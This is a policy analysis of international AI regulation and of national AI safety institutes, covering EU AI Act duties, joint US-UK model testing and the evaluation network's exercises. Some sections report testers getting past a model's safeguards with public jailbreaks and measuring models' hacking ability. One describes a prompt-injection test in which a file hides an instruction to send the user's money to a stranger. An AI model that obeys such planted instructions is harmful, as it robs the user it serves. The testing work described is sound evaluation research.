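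China has regulated chatbots and other generative AI services since August 2023. A company that offers one to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules make providers responsible for illegal content, including political content the government forbids. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the rules have little direct effect on them. The China AI Safety and Development Association has no role in enforcing the rules.

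| Place | Main rules for developers of general-purpose AI | Largest fine | Does the institute enforce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 30 million won | No, the science ministry does |
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | None | No |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | None specific to frontier models | No |
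| China | Generative AI rules of 2023 | Depends on other laws; regulators can suspend a service | No, the Cyberspace Administration does |

Companies have reason to be warier of the EU AI Office than of the other institutes because it both tests models and enforces the law. The office could use a flaw it finds as evidence against the developer, whereas a developer that lets the British institute test its model gets advice on how to fix any flaw found.

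### How heavy the European duties are

American companies and officials object to the breadth of the European rules and to the Commission's discretion in applying them. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large, mostly American technology firms, called the Code's burden "disproportionate" the day after the Code was published, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Meta declined to sign because it believed the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The US administration criticized the Commission's decision to confirm the Code as a compliance tool, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

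Some of the loudest American complaints concern European laws other than the AI Act. In July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies in response to an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fine doesn't show how much the AI Act costs a developer, but it does explain why American firms take the Commission's power to fine them seriously.

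The best argument against calling the AI Act unusually burdensome is that American states have similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules, proposals and voluntary commitments for frontier models, including the safety chapter of the European Code, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Most also cover security and incident reporting. An American developer that left the European market would still have to do much of this work to comply with California law.

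Illinois has approved a bill that makes third-party evaluation a firm obligation, which the text of the EU's AI Act does not do.

The same study also supports part of the companies' complaint. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations. State laws set a high bar for catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts violations of rights and harm to the environment. The penalties differ even more. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the hypothetical company with $20 billion in turnover would face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe.

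Defenders of the Act can also point out that the leading developers were doing much of this before any law required it. Twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Anthropic later proposed disclosure rules that resemble those in the state laws. Most of the large American developers then signed the Code, but the Act binds them whether they sign or not, and signing brings easier treatment, so their signatures are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. When a voluntary practice becomes a duty, a company also can no longer drop a test it has come to think is useless, or postpone one because a competitor is about to release a model.

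The burdens peculiar to Europe therefore lie mostly outside the core safety work, in the summary of training content, the wider list of risks, the size of the fines and the Commission's right to inspect a model from the inside. Inspection could conflict with US restrictions on access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models closed to anyone who was not an American citizen. If the Commission had demanded access to either model while such an order was in force, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Commission or the US government.

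## How national institutes test models together and how their methods reach the law

The EU AI Office can seek fines against an American developer, but it also works with the US institute on how to test models. Both belong to the Network, whose members compare test methods and occasionally try them on the same model. Their governments disagree about how heavily to regulate AI but can still agree on how to measure what a model can do. The methods have no legal force of their own, though a regulator could use them to judge whether a company has tested its model properly. The countries that write them may therefore gain some influence over foreign law.

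### The British-American agreement and the first joint tests

The two oldest institutes began working together formally on 1 April 2024, when the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, test at least one publicly available model together and look into exchanging staff. They would share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. Contracts can restrict sharing because a company that gives one government access to an unreleased model may not want another to see it. The two countries also intended to work with others on international standards for testing frontier models.

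Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute early access to their models, and the institute planned to involve its British partner in the feedback it gave them (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

The first model the institutes tested together before its release was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary" tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of the strength of its safeguards. The institutes asked the model questions with known answers and gave it tasks that required software tools. Scientists also watched it work, and specialists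 tried "jailbreaks", inputs meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

The US institute got around the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and the UK institute could also get around them routinely. The model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice biology research questions, but it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software. The biology results come only from the US institute because the UK institute chose not to publish its own.

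The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way before its release in December 2024, but without a section on safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, warned that their results did not indicate whether a model was safe to release. The table shows the main hacking results from both tests.

| Model | Institute and tasks | Tasks solved | Best comparison model |
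|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| OpenAI o1 | US: 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| OpenAI o1 | UK: "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| OpenAI o1 | UK: "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. On the American tasks, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The o1 results are more instructive, because each institute's results alone would suggest a different level of hacking ability. o1 clearly beat the older models on the American tasks but only matched or trailed them on the British ones. The UK institute wrote 32 of its 47 challenges and kept them private, which makes it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training.

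The scoring method also affected the results. The o1 figures count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. Averaged over single attempts, o1's score on the American tasks falls from 45% to 35%.

### The 2025 technology deals and the institutes' later work

The partnership continued after the US institute changed its name and mission in June 2025. The United States signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain that September, and similar ones with Japan and South Korea in October. Each has a short clause saying that the US institute and the other country's institute will work toward best practices in measuring AI models and developing standards for them, and improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do.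 The British deal also provides for staff exchanges, an idea the two governments already had in 2024. The clauses set non-binding aims and don't guarantee either side access to any particular model.

The US put the British deal on hold in December 2025 during a wider trade dispute, but by July 2026 the two countries' institutes were testing together again, this time on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

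One test simulated a company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. A second test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, was one Kimi K3 never reached, while the best American models reached it in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

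Testing a Chinese model fits the US institute's current mission, which includes assessing adversaries' AI systems. Cooperation on unreleased American models is less secure because the UK institute depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the White House. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

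Britain has meanwhile been making agreements with other countries. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute on evaluation practice and a June joint statement with Germany.

### How the Network began

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The Commerce and State departments hosted, and the United States became the first chair. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they are the same today. Germany and Italy had supported the idea in Seoul that May but did not join, and neither China nor India is a member.

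The Seoul statement called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that the statement did not define specific goals or mechanisms. In San Francisco, the network's members settled on three subjects: the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), and risk assessment for advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Governments and charities also promised more than $11 million, mostly for research on synthetic content. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, reported that South Korea pledged $7.2 million of that over four years and the US Agency for International Development $3.8 million.

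American officials wanted the Network to bring countries' approaches closer together. The first aim listed in NIST's fact sheet for the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, is to "drive alignment" on the science behind safe AI. If every country tests for the same danger in its own way, a developer faces different requirements in each and has to repeat much of the work. The Biden administration therefore already wanted to spare American companies some of the cost of foreign rules, and hoped to do so by agreeing on methods with the governments that might write those rules.

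Testing was voluntary, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the meeting that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", because otherwise nobody could verify that companies were keeping their promises. The Center for AI Policy quotes him with approval in *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), but also accepts that any requirements would have to be flexible.

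### What the joint exercises found

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They used three public tests that models of the time already found fairly easy, because the aim was to learn how to test together. The most useful result was a mistake that left the three institutes with scores more than five percentage points apart for the same model on a set of school mathematics problems, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

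The teams compared their code and read through the model's answers. They traced the gap in scores to the limit on answer length and the way each program picked the final answer out of the text. For instance, if a model hits the limit just before writing its final answer, "18", the program counts the answer as wrong. After the teams fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

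On a reading test, the institutes got different scores because they chose to instruct the same model differently. The US institute told it to reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean institutes gave it basic instructions. The model scored 82.7% in the US test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in the British one. If a law required 80%, the model would pass only the US test. The institutes did not decide which approach was right, because that depends on whether a tester wants to measure the model's best performance or what ordinary users will get from it.

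The US institute also ran a general knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain and published in February 2025, addressed that problem by testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, so every member except the United States took part.

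The same nine members carried out the third exercise, on AI agents, and published their first results when the Network met in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on hacking. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

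For the Singaporean part, the members prepared 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the two tested models only as Model A and Model B. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores the hidden instruction or refuses to follow it, and fails if it sends the money. Because an agent that refuses every request is safe but useless, it also fails if it refuses to read the file.

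Two other models then graded each attempt, and people checked the grades. The members wanted to know how often the automatic graders disagreed with people, because nobody can read every transcript of a large test. Translation was unexpectedly difficult. An agent's tools are computer code, and programmers in many countries write parts of their code in English, so the teams had to agree on what to translate. Seah and colleagues consider such questions of method more important than the scores.

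### The new name and the first common guidance

The US institute hosted the next meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took on the new role of coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a "re-focus" on measurement. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, had found the same word in a draft. Most of the Network's joint exercises had already focused on measurement, so the new name fits them fairly well.

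In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed on so far. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight practices for evaluators:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
- Report methods and choices openly, so that others can in principle repeat the test.
- Fit the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find the model's best performance or its performance in normal use.
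- Check for errors both in the design and in the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- Make sure the results hold up, by estimating their uncertainty and using realistic conditions.
- Take account of different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

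Most of this is basic scientific practice, but the pilot had shown how easily skilled teams can get different answers without it. The members also listed five questions they had not agreed on. By the Network's next big meeting, in Seoul in July 2026, individual institutes had written papers on three of them.

| Open question in February 2026 | Answer proposed by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a "risk model", a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | None |
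| What should evaluators put first when money and time are short? | France: work that could change a particular decision, starting with quick tests |
| What should they share, and what should they keep secret? | Canada: share as much as possible, but withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks |
| How flexible should templates for reports be? | None |
| How should they test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it? | Singapore: build realistic test environments and combine automatic and human grading |

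In Seoul, the Network also completed its first guidance document, for outside evaluators who test models on behalf of companies or governments. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring), make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and record and debug a test. The members plan to write about agents next.

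### What the US institute still contributes

The US institute is still a full member of the Network but has stepped back from some of its work. It helped lead the pilot in 2024 but isn't listed as a participant in the two larger exercises that followed. The first of those came out three weeks after President Trump took office and four months before the institute was given its duty to oppose foreign regulation, so that duty can't explain the absence. The Network's coordinator is now British, and none of the three papers on open questions is American.

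The institute has had more influence on the Network's written guidance. The Seoul document builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, the American institute's guidance on automated benchmarks. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) had noted that the consensus reflected much of the institute's work, including a draft of that guidance.

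In the same announcement, NIST gave a political reason for taking part. It wants the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The British account of the same consensus is about trust and shared understanding. Little in the eight practices seems distinctively American. Any careful evaluator would want an estimate of uncertainty, for example. The American interest is probably in getting other countries to adopt methods that American companies and officials already know.

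### From a shared method to a legal duty

In Europe, a test method usually reaches the law in stages. An institute or laboratory develops it, a standards body turns it into a technical standard, and a regulator accepts meeting that standard as proof that a company has complied with the law. NIST AI 800-2 shows how far an American method has moved through these stages.

The institute had released its draft for public comment by early February 2026, and by late July the draft was the main basis for guidance from ten members of the Network, one of which enforces the AI Act. But no member has to follow the guidance, and agreeing on a method falls far short of mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results as its own.

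The next stage, turning the method into a standard, is uncertain. A task group in NIST's AI consortium is working on a "zero draft" about testing and evaluation, and NIST could add its benchmark practices to it. Other companies and countries could rewrite or remove those practices once the draft reached the standards bodies. An international standard commonly takes about three years to develop.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that members seek consensus on safety-relevant practices, especially safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle dangerous abilities. The Network instead began with benchmarks, which countries with very different laws can agree on more easily. However, a standard for running benchmarks would cover only a small part of what European law requires.

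Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonized" standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. An international standard does not have this effect on its own. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a harmonized standard, and they may adopt an international text or write their own. The presumption applies once the Commission is satisfied with the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, was about high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models, so this process has not yet produced a harmonized standard for frontier models.

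The Network's testing methods may reach the law more directly through Article 55 of the AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not name the protocols, so the AI Office could draw on the Network's guidance, which it helped produce, to decide what counts as the state of the art.

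Suppose a company reports that its model answers 20% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses. The AI Office repeats the test with better instructions and more attempts, and the model answers 45%. The AI Office could cite the guidance on bringing out a model's full ability and argue that the company's test fell short of the state of the art. The company could reply that the guidance is voluntary and meant for outside evaluators. The AI Office would probably have the stronger argument, but it has not yet made that argument in public.

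In this example, a method that began in an American office makes a European duty stricter. A shared method may save companies some repeated testing, but it also helps foreign regulators tell when a company has complied badly.

A method can also spread through software, without any of these stages. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. The US institute built its hacking tests of o1 on Inspect in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, and they propose that Britain's accreditation service certify testing firms that meet requirements the UK institute would help set. This is still only a proposal, but it would give the institute's methods some official weight through government contracts, without a law on frontier models.

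American guidance may gain legal force in California sooner than in Europe. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a developer committed in its framework to following NIST AI 800-2, which is voluntary federal guidance, state law would require it to do so.

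## The argument that one US contact weakens foreign regulation

Some American trade groups and officials hope that a strong US institute will do more than spread test methods. They expect it to leave foreign rules lighter than they would otherwise be. None of them has laid out the whole argument in one place, but their letters and the Commerce Department's statement of June 2025 together supply five premises:

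1. Foreign AI rules cost American developers something that the US government wants to reduce.
2. Those rules leave technical points open, and credible tests and standards can sway the officials who settle them.
3. One American voice carries more weight abroad than several.
4. The US institute can be that voice.
5. Arguing for American interests does not destroy the credibility that makes the institute's tests persuasive.

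The conclusion is that foreign governments will regulate American developers less heavily if the institute speaks for the United States.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If several US contacts worked as well as one, the institute could still be useful as one of them. But if foreign officials stopped believing its test results, the results could no longer persuade anyone. Whether the institute can be the single US contact depends on who holds power in Washington, where Transformer reported that rival officials were still competing over AI policy in mid-2026.

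### Who has argued what

In July 2024, more than 45 organizations signed a letter urging Congress to give the institute a basis in law. The letter was led by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors safeguards on AI. The signers warned that without such a body, "the US risks ceding leadership to other countries (allies and adversaries alike)" that were already developing AI tests and standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Most of the letter was about American businesses, which they thought would adopt AI faster if they had trusted voluntary standards.

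That October, the same two groups led a second letter, this one to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Its 66 signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SIIA (2024), which published it. They wrote that the United States had a chance to lead through its own institute, "or risk letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology".

The letter makes the modest claim that if no American experts take part when other governments agree on how to test models, those governments will probably choose methods that suit themselves. That could be true even if the institute never persuaded anyone to soften a law. Signers could accept the claim whether they wanted strict international standards or none, which helps explain why consumer advocates and large AI companies both signed the letter.

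SIIA has made the modest claim in several ways. In 2024, it called the institute "critical" to the country's ability to shape global AI policy. That November, it gave Congress three reasons to authorize the institute: to avoid ceding leadership to foreign jurisdictions, to keep up relations with American firms, and to preempt burdensome state laws. By February 2026, in a statement collected in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), it was calling NIST's international influence "unmatched" while complaining that the UK institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart. If both points are right, American influence must come mostly from NIST's long record in other fields rather than from the institute.

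The stronger claim, that the United States can hold back or reverse foreign rules, appears in a letter that 14 trade groups sent to President Trump on 12 March 2025. The National Foreign Trade Council, one of the signers, published it (NFTC 2025). The groups asked the president to use diplomatic and economic tools to "deter foreign governments from adopting harmful regulatory models". They also asked the government to keep working with companies on voluntary evaluations, so that foreign regulators would accept American models. But they did not call for the United States to have a single contact or name the institute, and much of the work they described would fall to trade negotiators.

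Two days earlier, SIIA and seven other groups had sent Lutnick a much milder letter. i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) reproduces the letter, which warns that foreign competitors are investing heavily in shaping international standards and that cuts to NIST would hurt American companies. Four associations, including SIIA, signed both letters, so they evidently saw no conflict between keeping NIST's science strong and pressing foreign governments to regulate less. Lutnick gave both tasks to one office that June.

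The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took a position between the two claims in 2026. It reviewed the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would write the US institute into law with a budget of $100 million a year. Cato expected the institute to represent the country in standards bodies, "ensuring that international standards align with the US's interests". Aligning standards with US interests goes further than taking part in standards bodies, but a standard that suits American companies is still very different from a weaker foreign law.

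People can support the institute without accepting either claim. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues for a permanent testing agency without appealing to foreign regulation. Its argument is that customers avoid products they don't trust. It cites NIST's tests of facial recognition software, which developers submit voluntarily. The tests help buyers compare products.

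### What foreign rules cost, and whom

The trade groups' March 2025 letter listed several problems with foreign rules, including requirements that overlap with existing law, forced disclosure of source code and orders to store data locally. In June 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged Congress to resist foreign regulatory models "that would burden American businesses". Both complaints have some substance, but neither came with an estimate of what AI rules cost. The letter's one large figure, nearly $300 billion a year, is the US surplus in digital trade, not the cost of foreign rules.

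The relevant cost of a foreign rule is what it adds to the work a company would do anyway. Suppose a developer spends $10 million testing a model for dangerous abilities, as its own safety policy requires, and European law adds $1 million in documents and legal advice. If American diplomats got the whole duty repealed, the company would save $1 million rather than $11 million. They could save it much of that $1 million without changing the law, by persuading the European Commission to accept the company's existing test reports.

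Some American developers want similar duties at home. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request that Congress pass mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity before it adjourned. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes the list as broadly the AI Act, requested while Washington was pressing Europe to soften that law. A company that has asked Congress for such duties can't easily argue that they are intolerable in other countries.

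OpenAI could reply that it wants one set of rules instead of several, which is consistent with its position that federal law should override state laws on the same frontier risks. Smaller companies may be harder to satisfy because, as The Next Web points out, the large laboratories already do most of what OpenAI proposed, while a smaller firm would have to create a department to do it. The AI Act limits that problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the most capable models.

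Other parts of the industry want fewer rules. In October 2026, founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week praised the White House's hands-off approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). So the first premise holds, though the burden on the largest developers is probably smaller than the trade groups imply.

### Whether tests and standards can sway a regulator

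Better measurements will not change some foreign rules, such as the maximum fines and the duty to report serious incidents that European legislators set in the AI Act. But the legislators left open what counts as adequate testing, and on that question a regulator has reason to listen to whoever has the best methods.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* defends this premise most directly. It argues that without trusted ways of evaluating AI, the United States "cannot credibly lead the development of international standards", and that expertise would also improve the country's position in trade talks. The federation doubted that the institute could hire enough experts under federal rules, because new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers. It therefore proposed a separate national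 laboratory, which could pay more, to do much of the research.

Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reports that the EU emphasizes several independent verifications, so European officials would probably treat the result of even a good American test as one opinion among others. Influence can also run the other way. Axios presents the European practice as a lesson for the United States, and US officials who take American methods to Brussels may adopt European ones.

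A harder problem is that the United States has no binding federal testing rules for AI models that it could trade. Under mutual recognition, two countries that both require a safety test can normally agree to accept each other's and drop their own, which saves money for companies in both. California has rules for frontier developers, but the US institute can't waive them on the state's behalf.

OpenAI has made much the same point about American leadership. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called national legislation "critical for a US-led international framework for AI standards". Two months later he wrote that the country needed credible standards at home to lead internationally.

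The United States could offer other things in exchange, such as access to AI. In the July article, Lehane recalls a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an American-led forum that would give AI access to countries and companies that take part and follow its rules. Access to the best models is a strong incentive. But the offer would have to come from the companies or from the officials who control exports, and a country that disliked the terms could turn to Chinese models with published weights.

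A regulator might also accept American test results without getting anything in return, because they would save it work. The AI Office has some reason to do so because its staff is small. But it would first want to know that every important model had been tested and that developers could not quietly withdraw after a bad result, and a voluntary program can't guarantee that.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a way to close part of this gap. Congress would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the institute before release. The institute could recommend fixes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the institute missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The plan also includes yearly independent audits, based on common standards so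 that one audit could serve in several jurisdictions. Foreign regulators would then have a regular supply of American evidence, with gaps whenever the institute ran late.

Congress has not adopted that plan, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft's provisions on the institute would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Cato considers this a threat to the stability of the whole system. An international standard takes about three years to write, so the institute could lose its mandate just as its first standard was ready. A cautious foreign regulator would consider that risk before relying on the institute.

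### One voice or several

Having a single US contact has clear advantages. Suppose a foreign ministry is drafting a rule on how long developers must keep records of their models' behavior. One American official asks for six months, another asks for two years, and a third objects to any rule. The ministry can choose the American answer closest to what it already wanted. The software association BSA (2025) welcomed the remade institute in June 2025 because it could bring "needed clarity and consistency" to American testing. Consistency should be at least as useful in negotiations.

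In one important forum, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private nonprofit already represents the United States. ISO allows one member body per country, and the American member is ANSI. Companies, universities and agencies all send experts to work on drafts, but ANSI casts the vote. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9326, USA Act* summarizes a 2026 bill that would keep the private sector in the lead and improve coordination among federal agencies. Better coordination could provide much of the benefit described in the third premise without a single office.

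Relying on one US contact also creates a single point of failure. On 26 June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent two White House officials a letter about reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports were right, one instruction could have cut foreign governments off from the American evidence that was supposed to persuade them. A month later, the institute and its British partner published an assessment of Kimi K3, but that model is Chinese, so the assessment does not show whether the institute was free to report on American models.

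Extra federal offices would protect against this less than one might expect, because the same White House could silence all of them. More reliable protection would have to come from outside the government. OpenAI's blueprint warns against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper" for evaluations and says companies should remain free to use outside testers as well. The warning is about testing rather than diplomacy, but any one official would also find it harder to withhold evidence from foreign regulators if it came from several independent testers.

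A single US contact also needs a position to present, and American developers disagree even about who should check a model before its release. The table draws on *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' policy statements, and on OpenAI's blueprint.

| Company | Proposed check before release | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
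| Anthropic | Tests by a new federal agency | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A license from a new regulator | Yes |
| OpenAI | A mandatory evaluation by the US institute | No |
| Google | The developer's own certification to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | No |
| Meta | None, though the government would get partly trained models and technical help during training | No |

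The companies also differ on international rules. Anthropic wants global coordination around a standards body that could control pauses in model releases, whereas Meta's statement does not address international cooperation. An American official who told the Commission that pre-release testing was unnecessary would be siding with Meta against Anthropic, and the Commission could quote Anthropic and OpenAI in reply.

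Governments often represent divided industries. American trade negotiators, for example, have long spoken for both steelmakers and the car companies that want cheap steel. But disagreements among AI companies do limit what a single US contact can usefully ask for. The companies find it easier to agree on particular points, such as open weights. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies signed a joint letter on the subject in July. A US official would have much of the industry's support in asking foreign governments to protect open models, or to accept one audit in place of three, but not in asking them to stop regulating frontier models.

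### Whether foreign officials can believe an advocate

Testers have some discretion, and a foreign partner may worry about how an office with a political duty will use it. The 2024 pilot test showed that honest testers can get quite different scores for the same model just by instructing it differently. An office that wanted a model to look harmless could choose, from the instructions an honest tester might use, those that produced the lowest score for dangerous abilities.

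Suppose the US institute reports that a model solves 15% of a set of hacking tasks, and an American diplomat uses the figure to argue that the model should be exempt from a foreign rule. Foreign officials would reasonably ask how many attempts the model had and whether the testers had tried to improve its performance. If the institute could not answer because its agreement with the developer was confidential, the officials would probably discount the figure, even if the test had been excellent.

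The usual defense is that standards bodies have always mixed science with national interest. Delegates are known to bring proposals that suit their countries' industries, and the bodies still produce useful standards. American politicians seem comfortable with this mixture. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Raises Concerns Over Left-Wing Influence in Regulatory Standards-Setting* (2026), the committee's chairman, James Comer, insists that ISO stay impartial while asking NIST to explain how it protects American industry.

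Some companies want limits on how the United States promotes its interests abroad. ACT | The App Association's *Technical Standards and Artificial Intelligence* urges Congress to keep NIST in a technical advisory role and to reject policies that impose "unilateral U.S. interests" on global standards. The association also signed the March 2025 letter that asked the president to defend American interests in standards bodies. These positions are compatible if defending American interests means arguing for them on technical grounds and accepting that other countries may outvote the United States.

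The defense works better for methods than for results. Any competent laboratory can try out a proposed test method, so the proposer's motives matter little. Other institutes can also repeat a test on a model with published weights. They can't repeat one on an unreleased American model that only the US institute has seen, so they have to rely mostly on its account. Joint tests reduce this problem because a foreign partner sees the work for itself. A record of publishing unwelcome results also helps, such as the US institute's 2024 findings on the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An order to stop publishing would therefore harm the institute's credibility more than its duty to advocate does.

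### The precedent of data transfers

The United States and the EU have more than 25 years' experience of a similar arrangement for personal data. EU law generally restricts sending such data outside the bloc, which is a serious problem for American cloud companies with European customers. The Commission can lift the restriction by deciding that a country protects data adequately. The United States had no general federal privacy law that could satisfy the Commission, so in 2000 the two sides agreed on a substitute called Safe Harbor.

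An American company that wanted to receive European data certified to the Commerce Department that it would follow a set of privacy principles. If it broke that public promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against it for deceiving people. Europeans thus had two named American counterparts, the Commerce Department to run the program and the FTC to enforce it. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) explains that the FTC had no express mandate to protect personal data and relied on its general consumer protection powers.

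The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought both cases. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court objected to US intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data. The EU's US counterparts, the Commerce Department and the FTC, didn't control those agencies, so the court could have struck down both agreements even if the two had done their own jobs perfectly.

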